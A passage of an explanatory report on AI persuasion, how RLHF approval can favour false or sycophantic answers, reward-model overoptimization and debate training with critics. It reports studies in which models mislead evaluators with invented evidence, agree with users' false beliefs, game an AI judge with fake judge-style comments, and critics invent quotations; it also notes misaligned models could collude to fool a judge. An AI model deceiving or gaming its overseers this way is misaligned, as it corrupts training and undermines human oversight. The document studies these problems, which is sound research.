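People might also learn to dismiss arguments they know come from AI. There is little sign of this so far, since labelling messages as AI-generated has not made them less persuasive. Someone who already trusts a friend or doctor may still be harder for AI to persuade, and the experiments used only strangers.

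The effects also fade. When the researchers recontacted the policy listeners 5 to 10 months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 to 0.4, which was too small to detect. The effect on donations had also disappeared after about four and a half months. In the earlier experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues found that 36% to 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained after one month. Repeated conversations might make the effects last longer.

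Rival messages may be the most important limit. Listeners in the 2026 experiments heard the case for only one side of each policy question, whereas a voter usually hears both. If two equally good AI models each push her 13 points in opposite directions, they may leave her roughly where she started. An advantage for truth would then show up as a net shift toward the true side. But if only one side can use the best model, or its developer allows it to argue for only one side, the effects of the persuaders' skill won't cancel out.

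### Whether skill favours the truth

The 2026 experiments concerned opinions, but they also measured the accuracy of persuaders' claims. Listeners could hardly tell when a persuader was getting facts wrong. The share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate had a correlation of 0.05 with listeners' sense that their partner had lied or made things up. Accurate and inaccurate claims predicted persuasion about equally well, and inaccurate claims were just as strongly correlated with listeners' feeling that they had learned a lot. These are correlations, and a false statistic in a good argument for a policy doesn't make the policy wrong. But they suggest that a persuader with a weak case could add invented facts without becoming much less persuasive.

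The conspiracy experiments come closer to a direct test, because nearly all of the theories were false. GPT-4o moved belief by 12 to 14 points in either direction when it was free to lie. The later Claude, Gemini and Grok models moved it by an average of about 20 points in either direction. They were about 50% more persuasive, yet the truth advantage stayed close to zero on average. This fits the idea that skill helps both sides equally, but the average covers only three models, which differed widely. The participants were also unsure to begin with, so there was little truth advantage for greater skill to reduce.

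Comparisons between people and AI models weakly suggest that the advantage may shrink as persuaders improve. In the experiment with confident judges, Jones and colleagues found a smaller advantage for the more persuasive AI model than for human persuaders, though the difference could have been due to chance. The odds ratio was also smaller, at about 2.1 for the model and 3.8 for people, so a ceiling effect doesn't fully explain the difference. In Liu and colleagues' quiz, the ratio was 9.2 for Claude and 10.4 for people, but much of both figures reflects what quiz takers already knew. AI models also differ from people in speed, style and knowledge, so neither comparison isolates the effect of skill.

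Khan and colleagues varied skill more directly. More persuasive AI models made an AI judge more accurate in debate but less accurate in consultancy. In both set-ups, the questions were about a story the judge could not see, and a program checked the quotations.

These findings would fit together if the effect of a persuader's skill depends on whether anyone can catch a false claim. Suppose there are 30 good facts in favour of a true answer and only 8 that seem to support a false one. A persuader who makes five claims can defend either answer without inventing anything. One who makes 37 has to invent 7 to defend the true answer or 29 to defend the false one. The extra claims should hurt the false side if an opponent can expose inventions, but they help both sides if the listener is alone and can't tell which claims are invented.

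A large number of claims may also make the made-up ones harder to catch. A listener who spent 30 seconds thinking about each of 37 claims would need more than 18 minutes, longer than the typical conversation lasted. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that the AI's long, fast messages may leave people less chance to think of objections. Researchers could test this by slowing an AI persuader to human speed on questions with known answers and checking whether judges with more time for each claim reject more of the false ones.

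## What training on human approval rewards

RLHF rewards answers that convince people, so developers can end up with a persuasive AI model without intending to build one. The training can also make the model less truthful, even if people rate true answers higher than false ones on average, because strong training favours the highest-scoring answers, and those may be false.

### How approval changes the odds of a true answer

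In RLHF, developers usually reward a model for high scores and penalise it for moving too far from the original model. Training tries to make this quantity as large as possible:

average score − β × KL divergence.

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far the new model's probabilities have moved from the original ones. β sets the size of the penalty, so a smaller β means stronger optimisation. If training works perfectly, it multiplies each answer's original probability by exp(r/β), where r is the answer's approval score, and then rescales the probabilities so that they add up to 1. If one answer scores 0.1 more than another, its probability relative to the other rises by a factor of 1.2 when β is 0.5, and by a factor of 2.7 when β is 0.1.

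The effect on truth depends on the average of exp(r/β) among true answers and among false ones. If the scores in each group follow a normal distribution (a bell curve), the log-odds of a true answer, meaning the natural logarithm of its odds, change by

(μT − μF)/β + (σT² − σF²)/(2β²),

where μT and μF are the average scores of true and false answers, and σT and σF are their standard deviations. The first term is the average advantage of true answers. The second depends on how widely the scores vary, and it grows faster as β shrinks because it contains β squared.

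Suppose, using invented numbers, that true answers score 0.10 higher on average than false ones, but the scores of false answers have a standard deviation of 0.20, compared with 0.10 for true answers. The table shows what happens to a model that starts by giving true answers half the time.

| β | Effect of the averages | Effect of the spreads | Change in log-odds of truth | Share of true answers after training |
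|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | +0.20 | −0.06 | +0.14 | 53% |
| 0.3 | +0.33 | −0.17 | +0.17 | 54% |
| 0.15 | +0.67 | −0.67 | 0 | 50% |
| 0.1 | +1.00 | −1.50 | −0.50 | 38% |
| 0.05 | +2.00 | −6.00 | −4.00 | 2% |

Mild optimisation slightly favours true answers, but once β falls below 0.15, training favours false ones because they are more common among the highest scores. In an example where true answers average 0.6 and false ones 0.5, about 16% of each group score above 0.7. Only 0.13% of the true answers score above 0.9, compared with 2.3% of the false ones. A true answer picked at random would still outscore a random false one 67% of the time, so an experiment using typical answers would find a clear advantage for true answers.

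The example assumes that scores are normally distributed, training reaches the best solution, and the model can already produce answers across the whole range. Real scores may have an upper limit, which would stop the effect of the spreads from growing indefinitely. If the scores of true and false answers were equally spread, stronger optimisation would always favour truth, and it would do so even faster if the scores of true answers varied more.

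False answers may vary more than true ones. In the canoe puzzle, a correct explanation of why the water level falls has to mention the weight of water the rock displaces while it is in the canoe, but an argument that the level rises can use anything from the obviously false claim that rocks get heavier in water to the neat comparison with a full bath. A model that can invent evidence or agree with a rater's mistake also has more ways to make a false answer appealing. But true answers vary too, since some are clear and others are almost unreadable, so researchers would have to measure which group varies more for each kind of question.

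Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, prove a version of this result that doesn't assume normally distributed scores. They define sycophancy as agreeing with a user's false belief. Under weak optimisation, sycophancy rises if answers that agree with the user score higher on average than answers that correct the user. Under strong optimisation, it can rise even if the correcting answers have the higher average, because a few agreeing answers score extremely high.

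True explanations can also win most comparisons and still score lower on average than false ones. Suppose raters compare one true explanation with ten false ones. They prefer the true one 60% of the time against nine of them, but only 1% of the time against the tenth, which is unusually convincing. Overall, the true explanation wins 54% of comparisons. Reward models commonly use the Bradley–Terry model, in which the difference between two scores is the log-odds of preferring one answer to the other. The nine weaker explanations therefore each score 0.41 less than the true one, while the tenth scores 4.6 more. On average, the false explanations score about 0.09 more than the true one, so even weak optimisation would favour them.

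### When the model rarely finds the true answer

Training multiplies the odds a model starts with, so it can do little to increase true answers that the model almost never gives. With β at 0.5 in the example, a model that starts out giving the true answer 50% of the time gains about 3.5 percentage points. One that starts at once in 1,000 attempts would rise to about 1.15 in 1,000. Even if true and false answers varied equally, developers would have to lower β to about 0.014 to bring that model up to 50%. Optimisation that strong would also magnify any small error in the scores.

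In practice, a model also has to learn from only the answers it writes during training. If it writes 100 answers to this question, there is only about a 10% chance that any of them is true. Training can't reward an answer the model never writes, even if raters would have liked it.

The same arithmetic protects a model that already answers correctly almost every time. Shapira and colleagues point out that approval has almost no effect on sycophancy when the original model nearly always gives the same kind of answer. But strong optimisation can still make such a model much less accurate. With β at 0.05 in the example, accuracy would fall from 99% to about 64%.

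### Where RLHF resembles consultancy

During RLHF, the reward model scores each answer without an opposing argument, like the judge in a consultancy. The closest match is the open consultancy described earlier, because the model being trained picks its own answer. In the consultancy experiments by Khan and colleagues, the AI judge became less accurate as best-of-N made consultants more persuasive.

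The people who supply the training data, however, often rank several possible outputs against one another, as *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) describes. Seeing the true explanation of the canoe puzzle beside the false one might remind a rater of physics she had forgotten.

How often this helps depends on how often one answer is right and the other wrong. If both answers come from a model that is right half the time, and their errors are independent, half of the pairs will be mixed in this way. If the model is right 1% of the time, only about 2% of pairs will be mixed, and in about 98% both answers will be wrong. Shapira and colleagues note that only mixed pairs can shift the score of one group of answers relative to the other. Pairs of wrong answers still train the reward model to predict which false answers people find most convincing, and strong optimisation exploits that information.

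Judges in consultancy experiments decide which answer is correct, but developers may ask raters which answer is better, so a false answer can legitimately win for being clear or friendly. Some raters can also check answers by running a program or looking up a source, so comparing them with consultancy judges, who work in isolation, is too pessimistic.

### Rewarding agreement with false beliefs

Shapira and colleagues tested how often approval scores favour false answers. They took factual questions and added a user's wrong suggestion, such as "I think the answer is X but I'm really not sure". For each question, an AI model wrote 64 answers that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake, and publicly available reward models scored them all. The agreeing answers had the higher average score on about 30% to 40% of the questions.

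The correcting answers therefore scored higher on most questions. When the researchers applied best-of-N, sycophancy increased with N on the questions where agreement scored higher on average, and decreased on the others. Even when true answers have an advantage averaged over all questions, more optimisation can make the answers worse on a large minority of them. However, the researchers had instructed the model to agree or disagree in the scored answers, so these may not be typical of what it would write without those instructions.

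Shapira and colleagues suggest that sycophancy will be worse when the person who asks a question also rates the answer, because that person may hold the mistaken belief that the answer confirms. They haven't tested this. They also work out the smallest penalty on agreement that would stop training from increasing it. The penalty applies only when the user's belief is false, so developers would need some way to tell during training whether it is.

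### When approval rises and accuracy does not

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) reports the best-known experiment on this problem with human evaluators. The researchers trained two small AI models, now several generations old. One answered questions about long texts from QuALITY and argued for its choice, and the other wrote programs. The researchers then asked 35 people to assess the answers, with the text in front of them and three minutes to decide. They asked 10 people to assess the programs, with ten minutes to decide and the option of running their own tests.

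The researchers tried two reward models for the questions. One was trained on people's assessments of similar answers and arguments, and the other on users' general preferences between chatbots. For programming, they rewarded programs that passed the two simplest tests, which imitated how people had checked programs in a pilot study. In all three set-ups, approval rose after training while correctness barely changed.

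| Task and source of the reward | Rise in approval (points) | Wrong outputs accepted, before and after | Evaluators' error rate, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, assessments of similar answers | 6.0 | 41.0%, 65.1% | 42.9%, 58.5% |
| Questions, general preferences | 9.4 | 46.7%, 70.2% | 40.8%, 48.2% |
| Programming, two simple tests | 14.3 | 29.6%, 47.9% | 31.3%, 45.7% |

Training also seems to have reduced the truth advantage. With the general reward model, about half of the answers were correct both before and after training, so the evaluators' error rates imply that their truth advantage fell from about 18 percentage points to about 4. With the other reward model, evaluators did worse than chance after training.

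The model invented evidence both before and after training. Before training, the invented evidence was sometimes irrelevant, and the model might begin by defending one answer and end by defending the other. After training, its false arguments were more consistent and its invented statistics more believable. The trained programming model wrote faulty programs that were harder to read but passed all of the three to five tests an evaluator typically wrote.

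Wen and colleagues also trained models on whether their outputs were correct. Accuracy rose, and people accepted wrong outputs much less often than after training on the approval scores. This suggests that the flawed reward, not reinforcement learning in general, caused the problem.

In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll argue that the reward was far more flawed than it would be in ordinary RLHF. They found in the code that the question-answering model received only the first 482 tokens (pieces of words) of each text during training. By GPT-4o's assessment, in about 86% to 88% of cases this left out the information needed to find the right answer. The reward models received none of the text, so they could reward an argument for sounding right but could not check it against the text.

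Chandna and colleagues then repeated the training with the general reward model. They gave both models the full texts, switched to a newer AI model, and let it reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. When they kept the newer model but cut the texts short again, accuracy stayed close to chance. They didn't repeat the human evaluation or retrain with the other reward model. They found that about a third of the programming problems had been cut short, but didn't test how much this mattered.

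*Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF* includes a reply from the original researchers, who say they deliberately withheld the text from the reward model. They argue that real raters don't have time to check long documents and that many developers shorten texts to save computing power. This is a reasonable defence of studying such conditions, but the original paper presented its training as standard practice and mentioned neither restriction.

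Given this criticism, the experiment shows what can happen when the score contains almost no information about truth, as when a rater can't work out the canoe puzzle. It doesn't show that ordinary RLHF usually makes models misleading. The human result is still worrying, because the evaluators had the text and were misled anyway by arguments from a model trained to score well with a reward model that didn't have it.

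Chandna and colleagues accept that training on approval creates an incentive to mislead people, and say this has happened in real products trained on user feedback. But they question how strong the incentive is when developers use paid raters and give the models enough information.

*Machine Bullshit* (2025) found related effects in a test called Marketplace. RLHF raised the share of answers with a perfect satisfaction rating to more than 80%, an increase of 48%. The model also produced more empty rhetoric, vague wording, unverified claims and paltering (misleading people with true statements).

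In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) used a more capable model and a task with known answers. They trained a version of Gemini 2.5 Flash on difficult math problems, with the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as the judge. Both models could see the whole problem, so neither lacked information. When the model trained without an opponent, its accuracy on new problems peaked at about 73% and then fell, while its approval score kept rising. The judge also became worse at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and an even weaker judge failed sooner.

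This rise and fall resembles the pattern in the worked example, where truth did better as β rose to 0.3 and worse after that. The judge in this experiment was an AI model that never learned from its mistakes, so human raters might resist being misled for longer. But it assessed solutions that the trained model had chosen, which makes the experiment closer to RLHF than a consultancy with an assigned side is. When the researchers rewarded correct answers directly, accuracy reached about 77%, so the model was capable of doing better.

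### Errors in the reward model

Even if raters never made mistakes, a reward model would copy their preferences imperfectly. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured the consequences in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, using a large reward model in place of human raters. They trained smaller reward models on its choices and then optimised answers against them. The large model's score for those answers rose and then fell. For best-of-N, the score followed the curve d(a − bd), where d is the square root of the KL divergence and a and b are constants, so it peaked at d = a/(2b). *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports a similar decline for methods that learn from people's choices without a separate reward model.

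More comparisons delay the decline, but with rapidly diminishing returns. In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) find that with M comparisons, the best achievable improvement grows roughly with the square root of either log(M) or the KL divergence that developers allow, whichever is smaller. When the number of comparisons is the limit, doubling the improvement achieved with 1,000 comparisons would take about a trillion. The formula fitted well in tests with up to 300,000 comparisons, for both best-of-N and the exp(r/β) rule.

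Both studies counted the large reward model's preferences as correct by definition, so the results show how far a reward model departs from its raters but don't measure the raters' own errors. If most raters prefer the bath explanation in the canoe puzzle, more comparisons will only train the reward model to prefer it more reliably.

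## Training with an opponent who argues back

Unlike RLHF, debate training includes an opponent that argues against the model's answer and gets more reward when the judge rejects it. Irving and colleagues envisioned this kind of training, but most later experiments tested debates between models that had already finished training.

### How a debate becomes a reward

Kenton and colleagues ran their 2026 experiment, in which a model learned to fool its judge on maths problems, both with and without an opponent. In the version with an opponent, one model, the solver, read a problem, reasoned in private and wrote a solution. A second copy of the same model, the critic, read the problem and the solution and wrote a short criticism. A weaker model, the judge, then read everything except the private reasoning and decided whether the solver's final answer was correct.

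The researchers asked the judge for eight separate verdicts. The solver's reward, r, was the share of verdicts in its favour, and the critic's was 1 − r. If six of the eight went to the solver, it received 0.75 and the critic received 0.25. Training then made the more successful responses more likely in both roles. Kenton and colleagues explain in a post about the research that developers would use only the solver's first answer after training.

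Suppose a judge working alone accepts a plain correct solution 80% of the time and a polished wrong one 90% of the time. Training would then favour polished wrong solutions. If a critic can show the judge the mistake, the wrong solution's acceptance rate might fall to 30%. A forced objection to the correct solution might lower its rate only to 70%. Training would now favour correct solutions.

The solver can learn from this difference and become more accurate even if the judge becomes so harsh that its own accuracy falls. If the critic's objections cut the two rates to 30% and 10%, the judge would reject most correct solutions but still accept them three times as often as wrong ones.

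### An early result with hidden texts

For *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024), Arnesen, Rein and Michael trained a small model, Llama 3 8B, to debate copies of itself about QuALITY stories that the judge could not read. The judge was a version of GPT-4-Turbo that they had trained on people's verdicts from earlier debate experiments. As the debaters learned to win, judge accuracy rose by 4 percentage points. When the researchers trained a consultant to persuade the judge without an opponent, accuracy showed no clear trend.

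Rebuttals may have contributed little to this. The judge was right in 77% of debates, and in 75% of cases when it read two consultants who argued for opposite answers without seeing each other's speeches. Arnesen and colleagues found that training against an opponent roughly doubled how much of the story debaters quoted, while consultants seemed to quote less and repeat themselves more. Because the researchers assigned the sides, the experiment could show whether models learned to argue more informatively, but not whether they learned to give correct answers.

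### Difficult mathematics with a weaker judge

In the 2026 experiment, the solver chose its own answer. The problems resembled those in the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a difficult competition for school students. The judge, a smaller Gemini model than the solver, could solve about 67% of the test problems by itself. The solver started slightly below that level but soon overtook it, while the judge stayed unchanged. Except in comparison runs, the researchers used the correct answers only to measure the results.

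To measure how well the judge told correct solutions from wrong ones, they used the Matthews correlation coefficient:

(TP × TN − FP × FN) / √((TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN)).

Here TP and FP count the correct and wrong solutions the judge accepts, while TN and FN count the wrong and correct solutions it rejects. A perfect judge scores 1, and a judge that guesses scores about 0.

Suppose 70 of 100 solutions are correct, and the judge accepts 63 of those and 12 of the 30 wrong ones. The judge is 81% accurate, the truth advantage is 50 points, and the coefficient is 0.53. If the solver learns to fool the judge, the judge might accept 68 correct solutions and 27 wrong ones. Accuracy falls only to 71%, but the truth advantage drops to 7 points and the coefficient to 0.15.

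With a critic, the coefficient stayed stable for much longer than without one. The solver's accuracy on new problems peaked at 74.7% and then levelled off instead of declining. The peak was 72.6% without a critic and 77.3% with training on verified answers, so the critic closed about 45% of the gap.

Avoiding the decline probably matters more than the extra two points, because a developer without the correct answers can't see when accuracy peaks and so doesn't know when to stop training.

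The size of the gain is also uncertain. Kenton and colleagues calculated a 99.9% probability that debate had the higher peak, but they say this is too high because they treated several attempts at the same problem as independent. The 45% figure depends on a single training run with verified answers. It would have been 37% if that run had peaked one point higher and 57% if it had peaked one point lower.

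### What the players learned

Without a critic, the solver learned to win with tricks unrelated to mathematics, such as adding comments to its solutions written as if by the judge or the critic. By 30% of the way through training, about 90% of its solutions contained such comments. The judge's written assessments shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial. With a critic, the solver didn't develop these tricks, though it still took shortcuts and sometimes declared that a problem was flawed.

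Such tricks may be easier to learn than mathematics because the same trick can work on any problem. When the researchers cut the number of training problems to a fifth, skill at winning the judge's approval carried over to new problems better than skill at mathematics did.

The researchers also tried having the judge pick the better of two solutions, much as RLHF raters often do. In this preliminary test, the solver learned to exploit the judge even faster than when the judge assessed one solution at a time. The judge could compare the two solutions but had no explanation of what was wrong with either.

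The critic was instructed to be an "Honest Broker" and to confirm correct solutions. It often did so early in training, but rarely by the end, because it received more reward when the judge rejected a solution. Critics instructed to attack ended up behaving the same way. They pointed out steps the solver had skipped, but they also quibbled about the problem's wording, such as whether a number had to be real. Kenton and colleagues describe critics using bold type and capital letters to insist that a solution contained a catastrophic flaw.

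They don't regard a dishonest critic as a failure in itself, because developers keep only the solver's answer. They compare the critic to a defence lawyer, who argues the client's case whether or not the client is guilty. The training works only if false objections fail more often than true ones.

In preliminary experiments without word limits, that condition broke down. The judge favoured long arguments, so the critic's messages grew longer and it won on almost every problem. The solver's accuracy then collapsed. In the main experiment, the researchers prevented this by penalising critics for exceeding limits of 50, 100 or 150 words. However, a short limit can stop an honest critic from explaining a subtle mistake. The researchers think that debate training will normally teach models to exploit the judge unless developers restrict the players in some way.

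Another test separated a critic's ability to judge solutions from its ability to persuade the judge. The researchers trained the critic on a fixed set of solutions. It learned to classify them reasonably well when rewarded for correct classifications, but improved only slowly when rewarded for bringing the judge to the right verdict. The researchers suggest that the judge's verdicts may have been too hard to change, or too inconsistent for the critic to learn from.

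The researchers also weakened the judge by turning off its private reasoning and limiting its answers to fewer than 50 words. The critic then invented quotations and falsely claimed that the solver had misread the problem, and the judge often accepted these falsehoods. Accuracy was still higher than without a critic. Letting the solver reply raised it further, nearly to the level that the standard judge achieved without a reply. With the standard judge, a reply made no difference to accuracy.

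In one set of runs, the solver had instructions to give wrong answers. It did so at first, but training raised its accuracy to about the same peak as before. This suggests that correct answers were easier to defend than deliberately wrong ones. However, accuracy also recovered without a critic, so having an opponent can't explain the recovery.

### Why other experiments reached different results

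Kenton and colleagues compare their results with those of Wells and colleagues (2026), who also trained a solver and a critic on mathematics with a weaker AI judge. The solver became more accurate there too, but the critic learned to win with spurious objections. The solver can still improve in this situation because, as explained earlier, correct solutions can keep earning higher rewards than wrong ones even as the judge becomes too harsh.

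The difficulty of the problems may explain part of the difference. The model that Wells and colleagues trained could already solve most of their problems, and its judge could assess most of the solutions. Kenton and colleagues think this is why Wells and colleagues limited the model's private reasoning to 768 tokens. Easy problems leave a critic few real mistakes to find. If it objects only to wrong solutions, it can win at most 5% of the time when 95% of solutions are correct, compared with 30% when 70% are correct. To win more often, it must mislead the judge.

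Successful training therefore also makes honest criticism less rewarding, since a better solver makes fewer mistakes. In the DeepMind experiment, about a quarter of the solver's answers were still wrong at its peak, so the critic still had many mistakes to find. Kenton and colleagues also used more capable models. The two experiments differed in several ways, so comparing them can't show whether harder problems, stronger models or limits on the critic made the most difference.

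Arcadia Alignment's *Debate with self play best of n optimization* reports a test that used best-of-N in place of training. For 28 programming problems, formal proofs and visual puzzles, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote 50 solutions to each problem, 50 criticisms of each solution and 20 replies to each criticism. A weaker model scored the exchanges. The researchers could then make the solver or the critic more selective and see how each change affected accuracy.

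Without a critic, choosing the solutions the judge liked best lowered accuracy on the programming problems. Adding a critic removed this effect, but choosing the criticisms that hurt the solution most was no better, within the margin of error, than using ordinary ones. According to a follow-up comment on the post, extra criticisms helped mainly when the researchers averaged the judge's scores across them, which reduces the effect of chance.

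In a programming problem described by Arcadia Alignment, a walker starts at the centre of a network and moves at random until it has visited every point. The program has to calculate the average number of steps this takes. For a centre with two neighbouring points, the solver's formula gave 6. One critic checked this case and also got 6, and the solver's win rate was 59%. A stronger critic got 4, and the win rate fell to zero.

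Both critics were wrong. The walker needs one step to reach a first point, one to return, and an average of three more to reach the other, for a total of 5. The formula failed in this case, so the judge was right to reject the program, but the arithmetic that persuaded it was also wrong. A judge that can't check a counterexample may respond just as strongly to an invented one.

The two studies had different results on whether the critic needs training. An untrained critic was no better than no critic in preliminary experiments by Kenton and colleagues, but it provided most of the benefit in the Arcadia test. This may be because a solver can learn during long training what a fixed critic misses, whereas best-of-N only selects from answers the model could already write. Adding a critic also brought accuracy on some tasks close to its maximum, which left a better critic little room to improve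 it.

Elasky and colleagues didn't train their models, and their critic could agree with a solution and still win. It therefore had less incentive to invent objections than a critic that is rewarded more whenever the judge rejects a solution. In the three pairs of models where debate helped, judges accepted wrong solutions 7 to 10 percentage points less often and rejected correct ones about as often as before. This is useful for training because accepting a wrong solution rewards the mistake, while rejecting a correct one only withholds a reward. On the programming problems, adding a second model to defend the solution didn't help as much as adding a critic.

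In a later version, *When does debate help a weak judge* (2026), Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal added mathematics problems and concluded that debate helps once the judge is capable enough. The weakened judge in the DeepMind experiment still benefited from a critic, so the ability a judge needs may depend on the task and the critic's training.

### What this leaves unknown about human judges

All of the judges in these experiments were AI models, and all of the tasks had answers the researchers could check. Arnesen and colleagues came closest to human judgment by training their judge on people's verdicts. The experiments therefore don't show whether human judges would give a solver a better training signal after hearing a critic.

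People might be harder to fool in some ways. They would probably notice if a solution included text written as if it came from the judge, and they might distrust a critic who wrote in capital letters. They may also become more careful after discovering that a critic has misled them. But jargon and length can sway people too, and people who have to assess thousands of solutions may check each one less carefully.

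Developers might not use human judges in this way. Kenton and colleagues think it is impractical for people to assess very long AI tasks quickly enough for training. They expect people to design the rules of debate and audit the results while AI models give the verdicts. If so, people would still need to recognise when an AI judge had started rewarding false answers.

The researchers knew the critic had prevented a decline only because they could compare the solver's answers with correct ones. Detecting a decline will be harder on tasks without clear answers. For those, they suggest using a stronger AI judge in place of correct answers, though it might share some of the weaker judge's mistakes. They also warn that debate gives an accurate signal only if both players try to win, and that already misaligned models could cooperate to fool the judge.

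Researchers could test how debate training affects human judgment by asking people to judge exchanges recorded before and after the training, on questions with known answers. People should judge the later exchanges more accurately if the training mainly teaches critics to find real mistakes, and less accurately if it mainly teaches tricks that also work on people. Wen and colleagues made this kind of comparison for models trained without a critic.
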